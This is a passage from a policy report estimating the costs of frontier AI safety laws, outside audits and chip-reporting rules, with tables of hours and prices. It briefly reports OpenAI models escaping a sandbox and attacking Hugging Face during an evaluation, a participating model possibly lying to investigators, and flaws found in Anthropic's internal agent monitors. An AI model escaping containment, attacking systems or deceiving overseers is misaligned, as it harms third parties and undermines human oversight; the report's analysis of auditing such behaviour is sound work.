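The next table applies the method to a large developer that must comply with both California's and New York's laws and releases four frontier models a year. The first six rows use Claude's hours, including those for employee protections, which California requires. The last three rows are assumptions: 40 to 100 hours for each transparency report, 20 to 60 for each quarterly summary, and 20 to 40 for the disclosure statement. These assumed hours cover writing, review and approval, but not the tests the documents describe.

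| Task | First-year hours | Later hours per year | First-year cost at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, then yearly review | 400–600 | 80–120 | $120,000–$180,000 |
| Publication and contact with the states | 150–200 | 60–80 | $45,000–$60,000 |
| Record keeping | 200–300 | 100–150 | $60,000–$90,000 |
| Readiness to report incidents | 100–150 | 50–80 | $30,000–$45,000 |
| Employee protections and whistleblower channel | 200–250 | 60–80 | $60,000–$75,000 |
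| Legal and compliance systems | 400–500 | 200–250 | $120,000–$150,000 |
| Four transparency reports | 160–400 | 160–400 | $48,000–$120,000 |
| Four summaries of internal-use risk | 80–240 | 80–240 | $24,000–$72,000 |
| Disclosure statement | 20–40 | 10–20 | $6,000–$12,000 |
| Total | 1,710–2,680 | 800–1,420 | $513,000–$804,000 |

The first-year total falls within Rinehart's range even though the duties have changed, because the new reports take up much of the time that the audit would have taken. It is also close to the one staff-year of documentation in the middle case for a single model. Much of the paperwork is the same in both estimates, so adding them would count it twice.

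A developer that already publishes a framework and detailed system cards could deduct most of the first row and most of the transparency reports. Deducting both in full leaves 1,150–1,680 hours, or about $345,000 to $504,000. The whistleblower row is probably too low, since Claude counted time for the policy, training and notices but not for investigating concerns and sending the monthly updates that California requires.

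### How much a language model's estimate can show

Rinehart first tried the method in March 2025, on rules that already had official estimates. He prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year and in later years. For California's privacy risk assessments, the official figure was 120 hours in the first year. Claude's and Grok's estimates were 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT's were 90 to 250. For California's rules on automated decisions, the official range was 240 to 360 hours. Claude's and Grok's estimates were again higher, at up to 730 hours, while ChatGPT's ranged from 80 to 300.

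From this, Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted higher costs than officials did, and that officials may systematically underestimate them. His data support this only for later years, when all three models' estimates for the privacy rules were higher than the official ones. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimates were sometimes lower. For a federal reporting proposal, ChatGPT's estimate of 280 hours was also below the official 333, while Claude's estimate of 1,140 was more than three times the official figure.

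The official figures are a poor benchmark too. In a 2018 review cited by Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one burden estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement. If language models were trained partly on such estimates, they may repeat the same errors, so agreement between a model and an agency would be weak evidence that either estimate is accurate.

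More basically, the models had no records of actual compliance to draw on. Nobody had complied with the RAISE Act in June 2025, and companies don't publish the hours they spend on their safety frameworks. Rinehart took encouragement from work by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. But those researchers gave the models interviews with each person and then checked the simulated answers against the real ones. Rinehart's models had no interviews with compliance staff, and nobody could check their answers. A proper test would require running the method on a rule for which companies had recorded their compliance hours, and asking each model several times to see how much its answer changed.

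The method is still useful for drawing up a list of tasks. Claude included staff training and changes to contracts, which an analyst might forget. Its hours for each task are also specific enough for someone who has done the work to correct. Rinehart called his March estimates heroic and offered them as a gut check, but he has kept using the method. In September 2025, he used four models to estimate that a Californian bill on automated decisions would cost individual firms $2 million to $6 million over ten years (Rinehart, 2025).

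Rinehart took the differences between capable models' estimates of the cost of complying with the RAISE Act as a warning that the law may be unpredictable in practice. This view has some independent support from Governor Hochul, who complained when she signed the first version that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Print A is full of words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", so one model could base its estimate on a short document and another on a large programme.

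But the models' estimates may also have differed because they rested on different assumptions about the company, or because of addition errors like Claude's. Supporters of the bill can point out that even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, is the work of about 1.6 people employed full time for a year. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the State Assembly, argued that most AI companies would have to change little.

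The supporters' reading holds up better for the paperwork. Even if the true figure were three times the highest estimate, the first year would take about five people and cost $2.5 million at the in-house rate, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But one or two employees would not be the full cost of complying with the bill given to the models. Print A also required developers to have appropriate safeguards and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Claude's estimate included no hours for building safeguards or running tests, and it covered the staff time for arranging an audit but not the auditor's fee.

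### Evidence from the first year of California's law

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and after almost a year no developer appears to have published the hours or costs of complying with it. The number of filings isn't public either. Developers send incident reports and risk summaries confidentially through a state portal, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES will publish anonymized incident summaries every year from 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

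The state probably receives few incident reports, because the law defines incidents narrowly. OpenAI did not have to report even its models' attack on Hugging Face, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation in which it happened, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The number of routine filings is easier to predict. If five to eight large developers each send a quarterly summary, the state receives 20 to 32 a year.

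Published frameworks give a rough check on the hours needed for writing a safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and counted the separate commitments in some of them. Recent versions from Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic contained 39, 48 and 61 commitments. At 400 to 600 hours, a framework with 50 commitments would take 8 to 12 hours per commitment. That seems reasonable for drafting and legal review, but low if managers and researchers must also decide what the company is willing to promise.

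The assumption of one light review a year looks too low. Zhu found that Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older safety policy and published four versions of it between December 2025 and July 2026. If each of the three revisions took the 80 to 120 hours that Claude allowed for a yearly review, they would total 240 to 360 hours in about seven months. Anthropic had said that SB 53 largely matched its existing practice, but it now maintains a second document whose wording on updates closely follows the statute, which makes it harder to estimate how much of this work the company would have done without the law.

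Other companies may be spending less time than the law seems to call for. California requires a justification for each material modification of a framework. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's revision of June 2026 and found no published explanation for any of them. This doesn't establish a violation, because Zhu's definition of a material change applies to single commitments, while the statute's applies to the framework as a whole. But an estimate based on full compliance may exceed the time some companies spend.

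Companies also have some control over their own costs. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A short framework takes less time to write and is easier to follow than a detailed one. More detail also gives critics more to check, and disputes over whether a company has followed its framework take up legal time that lists of tasks don't include. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident in its compliance.

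Hiring is only indirect evidence of staff time. Anthropic's plan to hire one compliance officer, and later a small team, is consistent with one or two full-time staff working on the state laws, but a job advertisement doesn't show how the team will divide its time.

Public statements are not much more precise. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected before SB 53 became law that it would take "significant time and resources", but gives no figure. OpenAI, which had opposed the earlier bill SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to expand SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't find the present duties very burdensome, though a smaller competitor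 might. The change would increase staff hours considerably, because developers would have to monitor their models continuously as well as report rare events.

The first official estimate may come from New York. According to MultiState, the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may add reporting or publication requirements. New York agencies must normally publish a statement of expected costs with a proposed rule, but none seems to have appeared for this law yet. Until one does, any estimate for New York must allow for duties the department has not yet written.

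## Pricing an audit of a frontier developer

These estimates of staff time leave out an auditor's fee because the state laws don't require an audit. Two federal proposals and a set of recommendations to California's governor could soon change that by making outside audits compulsory for large developers. There are few market prices for these audits, so an estimator has to add up the costs of the auditors' time, the computing power they use and any specialist inputs they buy.

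### What an audit can include

The word "audit" covers work ranging from reading a company's risk report to spending all year in its offices, and costs differ about thirtyfold across that range. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these audits. At AAL-1, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which the paper sets as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors examine the whole company, use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors would check continuously and could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

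According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so a price for either would be a guess about methods nobody has developed. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could carry out audits helped write the paper. They know the work firsthand, but some would gain from more demand for audits.

An audit costs more at higher levels, partly because deeper access takes more of the auditor's and the developer's time. An auditor who sees only a published report can read it in a few days. One who also examines training records and the model's internal workings and interviews staff has far more work, and the developer must find the documents, make staff available and protect its secrets. Poor access can also raise the price. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection to a model with a cap on its use, and reach the cap before they can finish a large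 test. A developer that paid them by the day would also pay for the time they spent waiting.

A developer also has to keep paying if it wants its audit to stay valid. Brundage and colleagues say that a change to a model or to the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

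Scope probably affects the price of an audit most. An audit of a company covers its models, how it uses them internally, how it protects them and how its managers make safety decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, for an assessment that covered four weeks. The pilot dealt with only one danger, that AI agents working inside the companies might pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, and each addition requires different specialists.

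The price also depends on the audit method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes reviews of a developer's methods and reasoning from tests that outsiders run. A review needs little computing power, but it can't catch a mistake in how the developer ran its tests. Repeating the tests can catch such mistakes but takes substantial time and computing power, so assessors more often repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

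### Observed prices

The best-documented cost is the roughly $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI gave METR for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The work took six days instead of the planned two, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), so the credits averaged about $67,000 a day. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages.

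People could have read the messages for a similar sum. At one minute each, 70,000 messages take about 146 eight-hour days, which would cost $510,000 at the $3,500 a day used in the per-model estimate above. Ten people would have needed three weeks, so METR mainly gained speed by using AI. This made the investigation less reliable, because a version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

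The $400,000 for computing power excludes the investigators' time. Ten of them working for six days would add $210,000 at the same rate, so computing power would still be about two-thirds of the total. An estimate based only on auditors' salaries could miss most of the cost of an inquiry like this one.

The most useful figure for staff costs is the budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI sought $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, or $2,100 for each of 220 working days, including overhead. AVERI studies audits but doesn't perform them, so its budget is only a guide to what a nonprofit auditor might spend. The amount per person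 is well below the $750,000 that a researcher at a frontier developer costs in the middle case above, which helps explain why auditors are hard to keep.

Some tests also require buying unpublished software flaws. The head of EquiStamp put the price at $50,000 to $100,000 each and told Axios that he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments, which bid up prices. One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would save money but would mean using a hacking tool on other people's software.

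American public companies must disclose what they pay their financial auditors, and the largest technology companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year. These fees are evidence of what large companies already pay for outside assurance, but they are little help in estimating how many hours an AI audit needs, because financial auditors apply settled standards to accounts from dozens of countries.

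### Three worked prices

The examples below cover the cost of a document review, a pre-release test of one model and a team resident for a year. All three are based on a rate of $3,500 a day for auditors' time.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a model for the first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The example assumes three reviewers working 15 days each. It also assumes that the developer's staff spend six hours on each of 25 questions, at $300 an hour, and that AI help with the reading uses $5,000 of compute.

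The pre-release test uses the middle case from the per-model estimate: eight experts for 20 business days, $400,000 of compute and one software flaw. It leaves out that estimate's allowance for a second test if the model fails.

The third example is based on the arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). No price for the arrangement appears to be public.

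The example assumes that six residents work 220 days each and investigate four matters as large as the Hugging Face attack, using $400,000 of compute on each matter. It adds 60 days of work by outside specialists and $20,000 per resident for equipment and office space. The developer assigns one operations or legal employee and half of a researcher's time to help the residents, as in the pre-release test.

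| Cost | Document review | Pre-release test of one model | Resident team for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' days | 45 | 160 | 1,320 |
| Auditors' time | $157,500 | $560,000 | $4,620,000 |
| Administration, equipment and office | $33,000 | $33,000 | $120,000 |
| Compute | $5,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Specialist inputs | $0 | $75,000 | $210,000 |
| Developer's own staff | $45,000 | $62,500 | $750,000 |
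| Total | $240,500 | $1,130,500 | $7,300,000 |

The day rate affects the cost of some audits more than others. The next table repeats the calculation with AVERI's cost per person and with $7,500 a day, the rate in the high case of the per-model estimate. It also applies these rates to the resident team's outside specialists.

| Day rate | Document review | Pre-release test of one model | Resident team for a year |
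|---|---|---|---|
| $2,100 (AVERI's budget) | $177,500 | $906,500 | $5.4 million |
| $3,500 (middle case) | $240,500 | $1.13 million | $7.3 million |
| $7,500 (high case) | $420,500 | $1.77 million | $12.8 million |

Raising the day rate from the lowest to the highest more than doubles the cost of the document review and the resident team, but only about doubles the cost of the pre-release test, because compute is a large part of that cost. The British government considered paying £64,000 (roughly $85,000) for a review of UK AISI's methods, which is about half the lowest price for a document review. The AISI review did not involve protecting a frontier developer's secrets or questioning its staff.

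The cost of the resident team's compute is the least certain part of the estimate. Valuing it at the prices customers pay probably overstates the developer's cost, but a year with several serious incidents could require more than the four large investigations assumed here.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Doubling the team to twelve would raise the total to about $12 million, even if the developer needed no extra staff to support it.

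Small teams with deep access can find serious problems. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. At $3,500 per working day, three weeks of staff time costs about $52,500. The result supports securing deep access before paying for more staff, though nobody knows what the same person would have missed in the rest of the company.

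### Who pays, and what it does to independence

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the auditor a fee, as companies do for financial audits. But an auditor who wants the next contract may go easy on the client. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly who has written laws on AI auditing, says evaluators have told her they must be careful so that companies will let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted.

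Free credits avoid a cash payment but let the developer control an essential input. The practice is old. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it compute credits and some non-public access before it had formal arrangements with them. Credits also tie the evaluator to the donor's models. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI was the company under investigation, the source of the funds and the maker of the model used to read the evidence. An auditor with $400,000 in cash could have used a competitor's model to check the results.

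An auditor funded by philanthropy does not need fees from the developer it audits, but donations are hard to rely on. According to Kahn, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, or 58% of its goal, when it launched in January 2026. Donors can also have their own interests. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes AI standards and sees value in audits that check compliance with them.

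Donations also make an audit look cheaper than it is. If donors paid for the auditors and specialists in the resident example, the developer would pay about $2.5 million of the $7.3 million cost, covering compute, equipment, office space and its own staff. The lower figure would be a fair estimate of what a law would cost developers only if donors kept paying after audits became compulsory. That seems unlikely, since donors would then be subsidizing some of the world's richest companies.

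Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. METR took no money for the Hugging Face inquiry, yet Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A legal right of access might therefore protect auditors' independence more than changing who pays them.

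An evaluator's right to publish also matters. Infobae reports that Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish, but METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, does not. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified.

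Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's advisers suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Either change would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. But a company that can't choose its auditor can't bargain over fees by threatening to switch, so somebody else would have to keep fees under control.

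### The audit clauses in California and Congress

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. It creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks, but it doesn't require any developer to hire one. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

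SB 813 therefore adds no compulsory audit cost. It gives companies a reason to buy an audit, though, because a court may consider one as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, if somebody sues over harm from a model. From 2029, under a companion law, AB 1405, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and they must keep their records for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

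California may soon require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Newsom released recommendations for this on November 18, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing at every stage would be closer in cost to a resident team than to a single pre-release test. The advisers also proposed a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The published summaries don't include a rate, but each 10% of surcharge would add about $500,000 to the resident team's fees.

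Two proposals in the U.S. House of Representatives would make audits compulsory. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, would require a large frontier developer to retain a licensed verifier twice a year. The July 22 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit for large developers and continuous assessment for very large ones.

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
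|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Large developers: more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Large developers: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | The same large developers | Very large developers: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
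| Frequency | Twice a year for both, with checks in between | Compliance audit yearly; assessment reports at least every six months |
| Extra work | More audits on the regulator's demand; a new report within seven days if earlier findings no longer hold | The same for very large developers |

Under both versions, auditors could see unredacted records and question staff. The July text also bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying payment to the findings.

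The July compliance audit is the cheaper duty, because the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Recent frameworks contain roughly 50 commitments. If an auditor spent two days on each, the 100 days of work would cost $350,000. The total rises to about $490,000 after adding $33,000 for administration and 350 hours of the developer's time, the middle of Claude's estimate for the RAISE Act's abandoned audit. A developer that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years would pay about 0.15% of its average yearly spending.

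Continuous assessment would probably cost about as much as the resident team, so a very large developer might pay up to $7.8 million a year for both duties, or less if the same auditors handled both and didn't have to repeat some of the work. The June draft would have imposed a similar burden on companies with a little over $500 million in revenue. Many of those companies avoid the expensive part under the July text, but its lower revenue threshold also covers start-ups that spend heavily before they earn much.

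Neither version had become law by early December 2026. Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version, so the clauses could still change.

### The shortage of auditors

Compulsory audits would require more qualified people than currently do this work. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. An auditor needs both technical knowledge and experience of how companies manage risk, and Kahn reports that people with both often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Brundage proposes building mixed teams from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities.

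Staffing these audits would require few auditors by the standards of most professions. California's law probably covers five to eight companies. Giving each a resident team of six would take 30 to 48 auditors, and teams of twelve would take 60 to 96. But AVERI planned for only 14 staff, none of them auditors, and an organization that keeps its people inside one company can't easily use them elsewhere.

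In the first years, demand could push auditors' day rates towards the high case, in which eight resident teams would cost about $103 million a year, compared with $58 million in the middle case. Developers might cause part of that increase by hiring auditors, which would raise the rates of those still available.

Independence rules reduce the supply of auditors further. Under AB 1405, an auditing firm may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit. That excludes some of the people who know the systems best. The rule is worth having, but it is likely to raise the price of an audit.

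To avoid a rush, the FRONTIER Act delays its duty of continuous assessment until at least a year after the regulator licenses the first verifier with room for a client. But one licensed verifier is enough to start this waiting period for every very large developer. If no others had qualified by the deadline, that verifier could charge almost anything, since a developer without one would face fines of up to $1 million a day. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to entry, but the first report might come too late to prevent this.

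Prices could fall as more firms enter. Anthropic already uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and AB 1405 treats licensed accounting firms as meeting some of its requirements. SB 813 requires the state to accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements, which would avoid some repeated work. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so they wouldn't need to charge for that risk. Evaluators could spread the cost of building a test over more clients, and Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some costs.

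A low price might also mean a poor audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations are more likely to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. If a document review satisfies the rules, a developer could comply for about $240,000 instead of $7.3 million. Regulators' minimum standards for an audit would then affect its cost more than any change in auditors' pay.

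## Pricing the reporting of chips and computing clusters

Audits cover only developers that a government already knows about. Officials can look for others by tracking hardware, because training a frontier model takes months and uses much of a company's computing power, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper includes the reporting of large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs among the standard duties of frontier AI regulation.

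The United States also wants to keep its most advanced chips away from China's military and leading AI companies. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Officials are more likely to notice missing chips if they know where the chips are supposed to be.

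A rule can make the buyer report a large cluster of connected chips, make the seller report each sale, or require someone to verify a chip's location after delivery. Each has a gap. A buyer with something to hide may not report. A seller's report goes out of date when the buyer resells the chips, and a company that designs chips for its own data centres has no sale to report. A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing.

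### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed that September, is the most detailed American plan for buyers' reports. Its authority came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Commerce wanted to know which companies were developing powerful models or had the hardware to do so, how they protected the models, and what dangers they had found.

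Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company had to report if it did a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired or built a cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had network connections faster than 300 gigabits a second. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip at the time, performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which lowers the number to 50,000. Whether a company with a cluster of 60,000 chips had to report could therefore have depended on which arithmetic it used to measure speed.

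Companies would have followed the same steps every quarter:

1. The company emails Commerce if it has crossed a threshold or plans to within six months.
2. Commerce replies with questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to fix them. It has seven days to answer any further questions that clarify its replies.
4. A company with no new activity confirms this for seven quarters, after which it can stop reporting until something changes.

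Commerce estimated that this reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The commonly quoted figure of 333 hours per company, or about 83 a quarter, comes from dividing that total by 15, the maximum number of companies. If only eight companies had to report, the average would be 625 hours each.

Commerce didn't explain how it reached 5,000 hours. It had sent companies a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024 and could have asked how long their answers took, but the proposal mentions no such evidence.

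Most of those 333 hours would have gone to reporting on models rather than chips, so they are a poor basis for estimating the cost of chip reporting. The listed questions covered training plans, security, control of model weights and the results of safety tests. For a cluster, the executive order required owners to report only its existence, location and total computing power, which they should already know. If that took ten hours a quarter, it would cost $12,000 a year at the in-house rate of $300 an hour used above for paperwork.

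The proposal never became a final rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order still showed that governments can run this kind of reporting, though nobody tested its accuracy against companies trying to evade it. That reading is generous, because Commerce completed a survey but the quarterly system never started. There is therefore no record of what the system would have cost to run.

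### The dispute over the hours

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, told the Commerce Department that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. It cited industry experience and the complexity of the questions but gave no figure of its own. The US Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also called the estimate too low, according to Rinehart.

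CCIA's suggested changes give some idea of what its members expected to spend time on. It asked for reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, a clearer definition of a training run, and consistent guidance on measuring compute. It also wanted a simple way to confirm that a cluster already on file was still running, because the draft left unclear whether its owner would have to report it in detail again. Moving from four reports a year to two would save at most half the official hours, about 167 hours or $50,000 per company at the in-house rate.

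Commerce could have accepted several of these suggestions without losing much information. It would have lost more by requiring reports less often, because a company can order and install many chips within a year.

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected that compute is a poor measure of a model's risk, but it did not dispute the estimated hours. It also warned that open-source projects may have no clear owner who could answer questions about who holds the weights. Answering them could be expensive for a loose group of volunteers, though few such groups could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

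Commerce didn't convert its hours to dollars, so the table does, using the three hourly rates used above for the RAISE Act. It converts Rinehart's language-model estimates for the first year at the same rates.

| Hourly rate | ChatGPT: 280 hours | Commerce: 333 hours | Grok: 380 hours | Claude: 1,140 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official wage, $56.40 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $21,000 | $64,000 |
| In-house, fully loaded, $300 | $84,000 | $100,000 | $114,000 | $342,000 |
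| Outside law firm, $1,200 | $336,000 | $400,000 | $456,000 | $1.37 million |

At the in-house rate, the 5,000 hours that Commerce estimates for all respondents would cost $1.5 million a year. Using Claude's estimate of the hours, 15 companies would spend $5.1 million.

The only dollar estimate from a business executive is much higher, at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart attributes it to Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X. For 333 hours of work, that works out to $1,700 to $2,450 an hour. At $300 an hour, the same money would pay for 1,900 to 2,700 hours, or more than one full-time employee. That amount of work is possible if engineers must assemble test results every quarter, but Wan's company doesn't train frontier models, and Rinehart doesn't report how Wan reached her figures.

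The critics may well be right that 83 hours a quarter is too low. That is about two weeks of one person's time, and answering detailed questions about security and dangerous capabilities would involve engineers, lawyers and senior managers. But a large developer would need less extra time today than in 2024, because it now describes much of the same work in the frameworks and risk summaries that California requires.

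### A registry of chips

Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, examined a registry in which manufacturers would register their most advanced chips and later owners would report each transfer. It did not estimate the cost, but found that registration would involve only two or three American companies, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for such chips.

Registering new chips should be cheap for the same reason, since manufacturers already need serial numbers and customer records for warranties and export licences. If three companies each assigned five operations or legal staff to a registry, at the $375,000 per person per year used in the middle case above, they would spend about $5.6 million a year in total.

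Tracking resales would be much harder. Convergence Analysis concluded that the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a transfer between themselves. The government could try to require this by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Reporting would then extend from three companies to everyone who buys, leases or resells the chips, and an estimate based on the manufacturers would be of little use. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this much American surveillance. It also thought that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, would need more money to enforce a registry.

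In early 2026, the US Commerce Department drafted a tiered system of export licences whose strictness would have depended on the computing capacity planned. The first tier would have covered orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

### The Chip Security Act

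Congress is closer to requiring location checks. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version of the text, listed some that would qualify:

- Auditors could visit the buyer's data centre to count the chips.
- An American company that kept secure control of the chips could certify that none were missing.
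- Software could exchange signals with a trusted server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

An amendment filed in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) gave Commerce one year to introduce the requirement and also required export licence holders to notify the government. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would require chipmakers to share credible information that their products had been diverted.

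The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which calculates what bills would cost the federal government, estimated the cost of that committee version in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expected BIS to need ten more full-time employees to write regulations, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. At an average of $240,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million a year and $12 million over 2026–2031. Congress would still have to provide the money.

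Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, CBO also checks whether a bill's mandates would cost the private sector more than an annual threshold, which was $214 million in 2026. It found one mandate in the Chip Security Act. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips but don't need an export licence would have to give Commerce information on request. CBO expected them to have this information already, so the cost would fall below the threshold.

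That finding leaves out the cost of location trackers, audits and certifications for exporters who need a licence, so the bill could cost business more than $214 million a year. Exporting these chips without a licence is already illegal, and BIS doesn't have to grant one. Legally, a tracker is therefore a condition of a permission that the government could refuse. CBO doesn't count such conditions as mandates, so its finding would be the same even if trackers cost exporters $1 billion a year.

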